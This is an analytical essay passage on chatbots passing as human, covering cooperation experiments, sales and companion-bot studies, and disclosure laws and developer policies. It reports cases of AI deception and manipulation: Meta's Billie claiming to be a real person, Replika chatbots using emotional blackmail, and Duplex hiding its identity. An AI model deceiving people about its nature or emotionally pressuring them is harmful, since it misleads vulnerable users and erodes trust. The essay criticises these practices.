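With a human partner, the participants' most common strategy was tit for tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the partner's last move. With the AI, it was to cooperate unconditionally, although defections were so rare that this is hard to distinguish from tit for tat. People who cooperated unconditionally were trusting the AI, and their trust was mostly warranted. The AI began by cooperating in at least nine games out of ten, and when cooperation broke down, the human had almost always defected first. People would lose a lot by doing the same with an AI whose developer had built it to win their confidence and then exploit it.

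An AI that cooperates as much as possible may not get the most cooperation in return. For *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) told 1,152 participants truthfully whether their partners were humans or machines. Participants met a new partner in each round and exchanged messages before choosing whether to cooperate. Each AI agent had one of three personas. Selfish agents pursued only their own earnings, cooperative agents aimed to help their partner, and fair agents balanced the two, slightly favoring themselves. Participants cooperated with the fair agents about as much as with humans, but significantly less with the cooperative agents, and less still with the selfish ones.

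### Distrust, prejudice or less guilt

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues describe people's lower cooperation with supposed bots as the result of a prejudice. If people were prejudiced in the sense of expecting bots to behave badly, the label should have mattered most in the first round, when they had nothing else to go on. In that round it made no significant difference. From the second round, people cooperated less with a supposed bot even if it had just cooperated with them. They may have expected as much from a bot as from a human, but felt less need to return the favour. (Part of the later gap may also come from the program itself, which expected less of people after they defected and then made less effort to restore cooperation.)

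Anwar and Georgalos cite an earlier study of one-shot games in which people expected an AI to be as cooperative as a human, but cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it. In *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) call this reciprocity with unequal obligations.

The same pattern appears in a much larger body of research. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combined 146 studies that compared how people respond to a machine and to a human who performed equally well. The table gives some of the average differences, measured in standard deviations. A negative number means that people did or felt less of something with the machine, and the last column shows the range of values compatible with the data.

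| Response | Average difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behaviour, such as sharing money | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 |
| Moral engagement, such as feeling guilty | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 |
| Feeling of trust | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 |
| Strategic choices in economic games | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.01 |
| Trusting behaviour, such as relying on the partner | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |
| Revealing personal information | 0.03 | −0.16 to 0.21 |

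On average, people relied on machines and confided in them about as much as they did with humans, but were much less generous to machines. These studies appeared between 2003 and 2024, and the average participant was about 29, so the results may not hold for older people or for the latest chatbots. In some studies, a hidden person operated the "machine".

The experiment by Wang, Song and colleagues fits this explanation well. Participants rated the cooperative agents as more trustworthy than humans, yet broke more promises to them than to the fair agents. In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues had nearly 2,000 people play a group game with partners they believed were humans or machines. Allowing players either to reward or to punish each other increased cooperation with supposed machines, but only allowing both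 raised it to the level of cooperation with supposed humans. This would make sense if people felt less obliged to cooperate with machines, because rewards and punishments can partly substitute for a sense of obligation.

Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, found that American participants cooperated significantly less with artificial agents than with humans, while Japanese participants cooperated equally with both.

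Much of what disclosure removes in these games is therefore probably consideration, not trust. People may be right to show a machine less consideration if it cannot be hurt, but the machine is often acting for someone who can lose out. If an employee had hung up on Duplex, for example, the customer it was calling for would not have got a haircut.

The sales calls need a different explanation, because a customer who declines to buy is not exploiting anyone. Luo and colleagues report that customers who knew about the chatbot were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. They attribute this to a subjective perception of machines, since the chatbot was objectively competent. But it was competent at selling, and declining was a mistake only if the product was good for the customer, which sales figures do not show. The customers may also have been right that the chatbot was less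 empathetic. Some people may buy, or at least stay on the line, because they don't want to be rude to a human. For them, disclosure would have removed a pressure to buy rather than a well-founded trust.

Customers could fairly be called prejudiced if they turned down a good product only because a machine was selling it. To find out whether this happened, researchers would have to follow up both those who bought and those who refused, and see which group was better off a year later.

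### Why silence pays

Whether or not the customers were right, the company has an incentive to hide that its chatbot is not human. In the sales experiment, disclosing this reduced sales by about four-fifths. A company that has to disclose also has a reason to do it late, since Luo and colleagues found that late disclosure hurt sales less. By then, however, the customer has heard most of the sales pitch without knowing that it came from a chatbot.

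A company can also disclose at the start that its agent is a machine and use human-like cues to make up for lost responses. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) describes a field experiment in which a voice chatbot rang 11,000 drivers on YunYou Freight, a Chinese truck-sharing platform, to offer them work. Disclosure at the beginning of the call made drivers about 11% less likely to respond. Adding interjections and filler words, much like Duplex's hesitations, made them over 5.6% more likely to respond and lengthened conversations by 24.9%. These words still helped when the chatbot disclosed what it was. Drivers also told the chatbot more about themselves when it used them, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign of greater trust. Since the fillers gave drivers no information about whether the job was a good one, this looks like enchantment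 on a small scale. The platform has been adopting the changes.

The loss was much smaller than in the sales experiment, perhaps because drivers are more eager to get loads than customers are to get sales calls. But the two experiments measured different things, so comparing them doesn't reliably show how the loss from disclosure has changed over time.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) measured how much conversations with a chatbot changed people's views on a policy. Telling people that they were talking to an AI did not make it less persuasive. Also telling them that it was trying to persuade them, and how, reduced its effect by 6.8 points. The reduction did not depend on whether people had supported the policy beforehand, and it was not due to people leaving the conversation early. A company that uses a chatbot to persuade people thus has little reason to hide that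 it is an AI, but good reason to hide its purpose. The result also supports telling users about a developer's interests.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues ask whether people might agree to let bots pass as humans when this leads to better results. A bot could not ask for permission during an interaction, because asking would reveal that it is a bot, so people would have to accept a general policy in advance. The researchers compare such a policy to orchestra auditions held behind a screen, so that the jury cannot see whether a musician is a man or a woman.

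But a jury that listens to a violinist through a screen knows that the player's identity is hidden, and nobody tells it that a woman is a man. The closest equivalent would be a call that opened with "You may be speaking to a person or a program." This would hide which one was calling without giving the listener a false belief. It would not tell her everything she might want to know, but she could decide what to say with both possibilities in mind.

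Some evidence suggests that uncertainty of this kind does little damage, but it comes from research on a separate question, how people react when somebody else uses AI. Petrova (2026), in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, reports that people showed less trust, fairness and cooperation when they knew that a partner had let AI make decisions, but behaved normally when they were unsure. People may have resented their human partner for handing the decision over. The results therefore cannot be combined with those on chatbots that disclose what they are, where there is no such partner.

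### Knowing and trusting in companion chatbots

Games and sales calls are brief, but someone may talk to a companion chatbot every day for years. Sharkey and Sharkey predicted that constant reminders would not stop people becoming attached to a machine, and might spoil the comfort it gives. Bhat and Long cite research that indirectly supports the first prediction, in which schoolchildren aged about 11 to 14 described ChatGPT as "supportive" and "understanding" while acknowledging that it was artificial. Bhat and Long also cite work on people's informal theories about how a system works, and conclude that disclosures and fine print rarely correct these theories once formed.

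However, this research does not show how reminders affect users. A proper test would give reminders to some users at random and measure their beliefs, attachment and comfort separately over several months. Random assignment matters because people choose how much to use a chatbot. As *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* points out, people who use chatbots more heavily also tend to become more dependent on them, but this does not establish which causes which. Loneliness, for example, might lead people both to use chatbots more and to become dependent on them.

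Measuring different kinds of trust would also help. Sætra borrows a distinction between trusting that someone means well and trusting that they are honest. In certain games, kind lies can increase trust, and a flattering companion might likewise gain users' trust in its good intentions while losing their trust in its honesty.

### The culture of trust

Sætra's main concern is that deception by robots will make people trust one another less. He describes two ways this could happen. First, individuals learn from experience, so someone who finds that a robot she trusted has deceived her will be slower to trust again. Second, people let down by unreliable institutions may become suspicious of strangers, acquaintances and even their families. Dealings with deceptive robots could then weaken norms of trust and cooperation between people.

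He adds that evolution might eventually favour people who are less sensitive to social cues, because they would be harder for robots to exploit. This part of the argument is much weaker, since evolution takes many generations and developers change their products every few months.

The effect on other people does not have to involve any irrational suspicion. Suppose people agree to 40% of requests from callers they know are human, and to 10% from callers they know are machines. If machines do not identify themselves, people have to respond to every caller in the same way. If *m* is the proportion of callers that are machines, and people have a fair idea of what it is, they might agree to

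40 × (1 − *m*) + 10 × *m*

per cent of requests. When one caller in ten is a machine, this comes to 37%, and when half are machines it comes to 25%. A machine that conceals what it is gets more agreement than the 10% it would get openly, while every human caller gets less than 40%. The developer gains from trust that people built up with one another, and the human callers bear the cost. If machines had to identify themselves, the human callers would keep their 40%.

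Sætra asks for empirical research on how much robot deception affects trust. To support his argument, researchers would need to show that people who discover a machine's deception trust machines less and then trust other people less, and that this loss of trust lasts and spreads to people whom no machine has deceived.

The evidence that people trust machines less after a deception is mixed. In the experiment by Wang, Song and colleagues, the fair agents sometimes visibly broke promises to cooperate, yet people cooperated more with them than with the cooperative agents, which always kept their promises. Cooperation was low only with agents that broke promises frequently. The agents differed in other ways too, so the broken promises may not have caused the difference, but the result does not fit a simple rule that people stop cooperating after one broken promise. These promises also concerned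 a single move in a game, and someone who discovers that a friend of two years is a program might react very differently.

Some evidence suggests that machines can change how people treat one another. Yasseri and colleagues describe an experiment in which pairs of people drove robotic vehicles remotely and had to give way to each other. Automatic help with braking and steering affected how drivers reciprocated when the other gave way, and the researchers also tracked the drivers' behaviour after switching the help off. Anwar and Georgalos cite other evidence that people carry over behaviour from encounters with bots to later encounters with humans. But the driving experiment involved no deception, so it supports only the general idea that machines can affect how people behave towards each other.

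*Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026), an experiment on groups that included an AI agent, concluded that cooperation depended on how members behaved, not on whether they were human or AI. If this is generally true, machines would damage norms of cooperation only through what they do, such as deceiving people or taking advantage of them, and not merely by being present.

Yasseri and colleagues treat lasting changes across a society as proposals rather than established findings. Researchers could test an earlier step in Sætra's argument fairly cheaply. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues had 160 people play against a bot that they believed was human. Researchers could repeat this, tell half of the players the truth afterwards, and then have everyone play against a real person. If the players who had learned of the deception cooperated less than the others, this would be direct evidence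 that a machine's deception can damage trust between people.

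## What laws and developers' own policies require

Since 2018, California, New York, the European Union and China have adopted rules on machines that people may mistake for humans. American consumer law covered some of the same conduct long before then. The rules differ on whether a company breaks the law only if it intends to create a false belief, and on whether telling users that they are dealing with a machine is enough to comply.

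### Laws that depend on intent

California's bot law, which took effect in July 2019, is the closest to the intentional definition of deception. Its main provision, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, covers anyone who uses a bot to communicate online with a person in California. The user of the bot breaks the law only if he or she:

1. intends to mislead the other person about the bot's artificial identity;
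2. does so in order to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the communication; and
3. does this to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote.

This definition is much narrower than Carson's, except that it does not require the deception to succeed. Even if Google wanted the salon employee to think that Duplex was a person, the law would not have covered the call, because it covers only online communication and the call was made by telephone. If a customer really wanted the appointment, the call also told the employee nothing false about its content. A sales chatbot that passed for a human on a website but described its product accurately might also be lawful. A prosecutor could reply that the speaker's identity is part of the content, but then the second condition would add almost nothing to the first. Meta's chatbot Big sis Billie was not selling anything or seeking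 votes when it claimed to be real, so the law would not have covered that claim even if an employee had scripted it.

Under this law, anyone who discloses that a bot is a bot is not liable under the section, provided that the disclosure is "clear, conspicuous, and reasonably designed to inform" people. This makes sense for a law about hidden identity, but the section does not mention a bot that discloses what it is and later denies it. A court might decide that a notice was not reasonably designed to inform people if the bot went on to contradict it, though the wording does not settle the point.

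The EU's AI Act mixes the intentional and effect-based definitions. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. "Purposefully" suggests that somebody must have chosen a deceptive technique, but "or the effect" means that nobody need have intended the distortion. A recital to the Act adds that the company need not have intended the harm.

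On a strict reading of "purposefully", the ban in Article 5 does not cover a company that keeps its most engaging chatbot without asking why users like it. On a looser reading, choosing to optimise for engagement is enough to count as purposeful. Either way, the requirement of significant harm excludes most of the cases that philosophers argue about. For example, a companion program that says "I missed you" does not break Article 5 merely because a user believes it.

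### Laws that do not require intent

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983) defines a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what they do or decide about a product. Both statements and omissions can be deceptive.

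The FTC does not have to prove that a company meant to mislead anyone, or even that it misled anyone. In this respect, its standard is closer to Tarsney's than to the definitions based on intent or effect. The standard works this way so that the FTC can act before people are harmed.

If a company aims a practice at a particular group, such as children or older people, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would respond.

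California dropped the requirement of intent in its newer law on companion chatbots, SB 243, which has been in force since 1 January 2026. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22602*, if a companion chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it is human, its operator must give a clear and conspicuous notice that it is artificially generated and not human. The notice is required even if the operator isn't trying to mislead anyone or sell anything.

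The reasonable-person standard creates a difficulty because an operator could argue that no reasonable adult would mistake its chatbot for a human, and that it therefore owes no notice to a confused adult who does. This argument is somewhat circular, because whether a reasonable person would be fooled depends partly on how clearly the screen already identifies the chatbot as a machine.

Minors get more protection than the general rule provides. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, SB 243 requires operators to tell minors that they are interacting with AI, and to remind them periodically that the chatbot is AI and that they should take a break. An adult with dementia may need these reminders just as much, but is covered only by the general rule.

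SB 243 also lets people who have suffered an injury sue the operator directly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that this could lead to large damages claims. The risk of being sued gives companies a reason to take the notice seriously even if no official ever inspects it.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The EU's disclosure rule is broader, covering nearly all AI systems that interact directly with people, not just companions. Under Article 50(1) of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, providers must design these systems so that people are informed that they are interacting with AI. Less than two weeks before the rule began to apply, the European Commission published its interpretation of this duty in *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). Only the EU's Court of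 Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* notes that the Commission means the guidelines to shape how national authorities enforce the rules.

A provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market or into service under their own name, even if they are based outside Europe or offer it for free. This definition helps identify who is responsible for a chatbot when many people, and often several companies, make it. A firm that modifies another company's system with new training data and releases it under its own brand becomes the provider of the new system, and cannot avoid responsibility on the grounds that the model came from elsewhere.

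The guidelines would also change a call like Duplex's, because AI agents that make bookings or negotiate contracts have to disclose that they are artificial and whom they are acting for. If the provider cannot predict whether an agent will deal with people, it has to build the agent to identify itself whenever it is reasonably likely to be dealing with a person. The person who answers the telephone therefore gets the same protection as the customer who chose to use the agent, but would still not learn what the agent's maker gains from the call, unless the maker counts as someone the agent is acting for.

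Some common ways of informing people do not meet the standard on their own. The European Commission rejects notices that appear only in the terms and conditions, and labels such as "assistant", which could describe a person. It also rejects general statements that a website uses AI, because they do not tell users which replies come from a machine.

Providers do not have to inform people if the interaction with AI is obvious to someone who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". This phrase comes from European consumer law, and read alone it has the same weakness as California's "reasonable person" standard. The Commission says the exception should apply only where there is almost no doubt, and the provider has to show that it applies. The provider also has to consider everyone who is likely to encounter the system, and to expect less of an audience that includes children,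 older people or people with disabilities. If such people can use a system and its nature is less obvious to them, the provider cannot rely on the exception.

In the examples, a coding assistant that only professional programmers can use is exempt, and so is a computer-controlled character in a single-player game if all its users can tell what it is. A robotic pet that looks very like a real animal and imitates a pet's behaviour is not exempt. The duty to inform could therefore apply to a robot like Paro, if it meets the Act's definition of an AI system. Sorell and Draper's defence of Paro's design would not remove that duty, which depends on what people can be expected to notice.

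The Commission wants notices for vulnerable groups to ensure their "full understanding". Simpler words may be enough for a child, but no wording will achieve this for someone who forgets the notice within minutes.

(Article 50 does not apply to systems that researchers develop and use solely for research. They can therefore still test whether people can tell a machine's voice from a human's without giving away the answer.)

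### How often users must be told

New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to tell every user, in speech or in writing, that they are not communicating with a human (New York State Senate, *Section 1702 Notifications*, 2025). The requirement applies even when the user already knows this, which avoids California's argument about whether a reasonable person would be fooled.

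In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, state assembly member Alex Bores says that people who know a companion is AI still start to treat it as if it were human, and that a reminder interrupts their growing attachment. So the law is only partly meant to correct false beliefs. There is still little evidence on whether such reminders work.

China's rules also focus on attachment. Five government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services in April 2026, and the measures took effect on 15 July. They cover services that imitate a person's personality, thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, work assistants and educational tools that do not provide such interaction, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional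 Interaction Services* (2026).

The table compares when users of a companion chatbot have to be told what it is.

| Rules | Who gets a notice | When |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 243) | Minors, and everyone if the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person | Periodic reminders for minors |
| New York | Every user | At the start of an interaction, but not necessarily more than once a day, and at least every three hours if it continues |
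| EU (Article 50 and guidelines) | Everyone, unless the interaction with AI is obvious | By the first interaction, with reminders likely to be necessary for companions, and whenever someone asks |
| China | Every user | A general duty to inform, with pop-up reminders if the user shows signs of excessive dependence |

China also requires services to remind users how long they have been on after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins list this among the measures for users who show signs of dependence, but in the law firm City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), it applies to anyone who uses a service for that long.

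Timed reminders mainly reach people who use a companion for hours in one sitting. They do little for someone who talks to one for forty minutes every evening, who would get one notice a night in New York. Thongbue Wongbandue's exchange with Billie was so short that he might never have seen a three-hour reminder.

The EU guidelines deal better with the situation of Wongbandue, who asked repeatedly about the system's nature. Providers must ensure that a system discloses its nature whenever someone asks, and when the conversation suggests that someone is probably confused about it. The New York provision has no such requirement. An operator that gives the daily notice could comply with the provision even if the companion answered a direct question falsely, although that answer might break other laws.

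### Duties that a notice does not discharge

The European Commission stresses that a system can meet the disclosure rule in Article 50 and still be illegal under another part of the Act, including the ban in Article 5. If a company told users they were talking to AI and then used deceptive techniques to get their savings, the notice would not be a defence. European consumer law separately prohibits misleading statements and omissions about a product's main characteristics, and for a companion app the use of AI may be one of these. If so, the company would have to disclose it before the customer signs up, even if it would be obvious once the conversation started.

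In its 1983 statement, the FTC similarly warned that written disclosures or fine print may not be enough to correct a misleading claim, because people often do not read them. The FTC looks at the impression that consumers take away. A chatbot that claims to be real in the middle of an emotional conversation makes a stronger impression than a small "AI" label under its name.

China goes furthest in regulating what companies do after disclosure. Article 10 of the measures forbids providers to design a service with the goal of replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing addiction. Article 8 forbids excessive pandering that makes users emotionally dependent and damages their real relationships. It also forbids psychological manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions against their own interests. These bans have no exception for users who know they are talking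 to a machine. When a user asks to leave, the provider must stop the service promptly and may not use further conversation to keep them. That would rule out the emotional blackmail that researchers recorded in Replika's chatbots.

Article 10 is about goals, so a company could say that it never aimed at addiction and had not looked into why users stayed. But the measures also make it harder for providers to avoid examining how people use their services. In City-Yuwa's translation, providers must assess a service's safety before launch and when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment must cover how long people use the service, how old they are, and how the provider recognises and handles users in extreme distress. It does not have to cover what users believe about the chatbot, so a provider could complete it without discovering that many of them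 think it loves them.

The fines are small. Latham & Watkins put the highest fine at about $30,000, for violations that endanger life or health and have harmful consequences. For a large company, the authorities' power to suspend new registrations or close the service matters much more.

California has also gone beyond requiring disclosure, at least for children. On 10 September 2026 the governor signed SB 1119, named after Adam Raine, the teenager whose parents are suing OpenAI. According to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026), the law will limit the time minors can spend with chatbots and require operators to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported the law. California statutes normally take effect the January after they are signed, so operators are probably still working under the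 2025 rules this December.

The new law suits the Raine case better than a disclosure rule would, because Raine's parents complain mainly that he depended on ChatGPT, not that he believed it was a person.

### What developers tell their models to say

Some developers have published policies on whether their chatbots may claim to be human. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which the company released in January 2026 and uses in training, states that Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who asks directly and sincerely. Businesses that build products on Claude may give it another name and personality, but they may not instruct it to deceive users into thinking they are talking to a human.

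The honesty rules in Anthropic's constitution apply to sincere assertions, so what Claude says in a role-play the user set up does not count as lying. If a user asks Claude to play a ship's captain and then asks the captain whether he is a real man, Claude can answer "Aye". This is reasonable because the user wrote the premise and is not deceived. The exception depends on who set up the fiction. Meta, not Wongbandue, created Billie's persona, so a model following Anthropic's rule should have told him that it was not a real person.

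The hard part is recognising a sincere question. Someone who has spent weeks in a romantic role-play may ask "Are you real?" as a line in the story or because she has begun to wonder, and she may not be sure which. A model that wrongly treats the question as play may confirm a false belief she is about to act on. This is usually much worse than spoiling a moment of the game by wrongly treating the question as sincere, so the model has a reason to step out of the story when in doubt. The EU guidelines require disclosure to anyone who asks and mention no exception for role-play, so a provider in Europe also has a legal reason to be cautious.

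OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models' behaviour, contains a general rule on honesty. By default, the assistant should not mislead the user, either by saying something untrue or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. A false claim to be human would clearly break this rule. The part about withholding information could also require a model to correct a user who has plainly taken it for a person, even if the user never asks. The words "by default" leave room for fiction that the user has requested.

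These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but training does not guarantee that the models will behave that way. The documents also bind only the companies that write them. Publishing them still has some legal significance in the United States, where the FTC has long treated broken promises in privacy policies as deceptive. A company might face the same charge if it promised that its model would never claim to be human while knowing that it often did.

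### What followed Big sis Billie's claim to be real

Meta's rulebook had no equivalent of Anthropic's rule when Billie told Wongbandue that it was real. Four months after he died, Horwitz found that Billie was still flirting with users. In August 2025, Reuters published his report and another on the same rulebook, which had allowed chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that it removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them.

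The official response also concentrated on children. Within days, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into Meta's policies. In September 2025 the FTC ordered Meta and six other companies to explain how they tested and monitored their companion chatbots, particularly for effects on children and teenagers. Hawley and the FTC were requesting information, not accusing the companies of deception, and neither inquiry was mainly about a chatbot that tells an adult it is a real woman.

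Most of the rules described above would not have helped Wongbandue, who lived in New Jersey and died before the companion laws in New York and California took effect. The FTC's standard already applied, and under it Meta's intentions would not have mattered. The chatbot's statement "I'm REAL" was an express claim about the product that was likely to affect whether someone kept using it. Meta could have answered that a reasonable user would have noticed the labels. The FTC would then have had to decide whether those labels could outweigh what the chatbot said when he asked.
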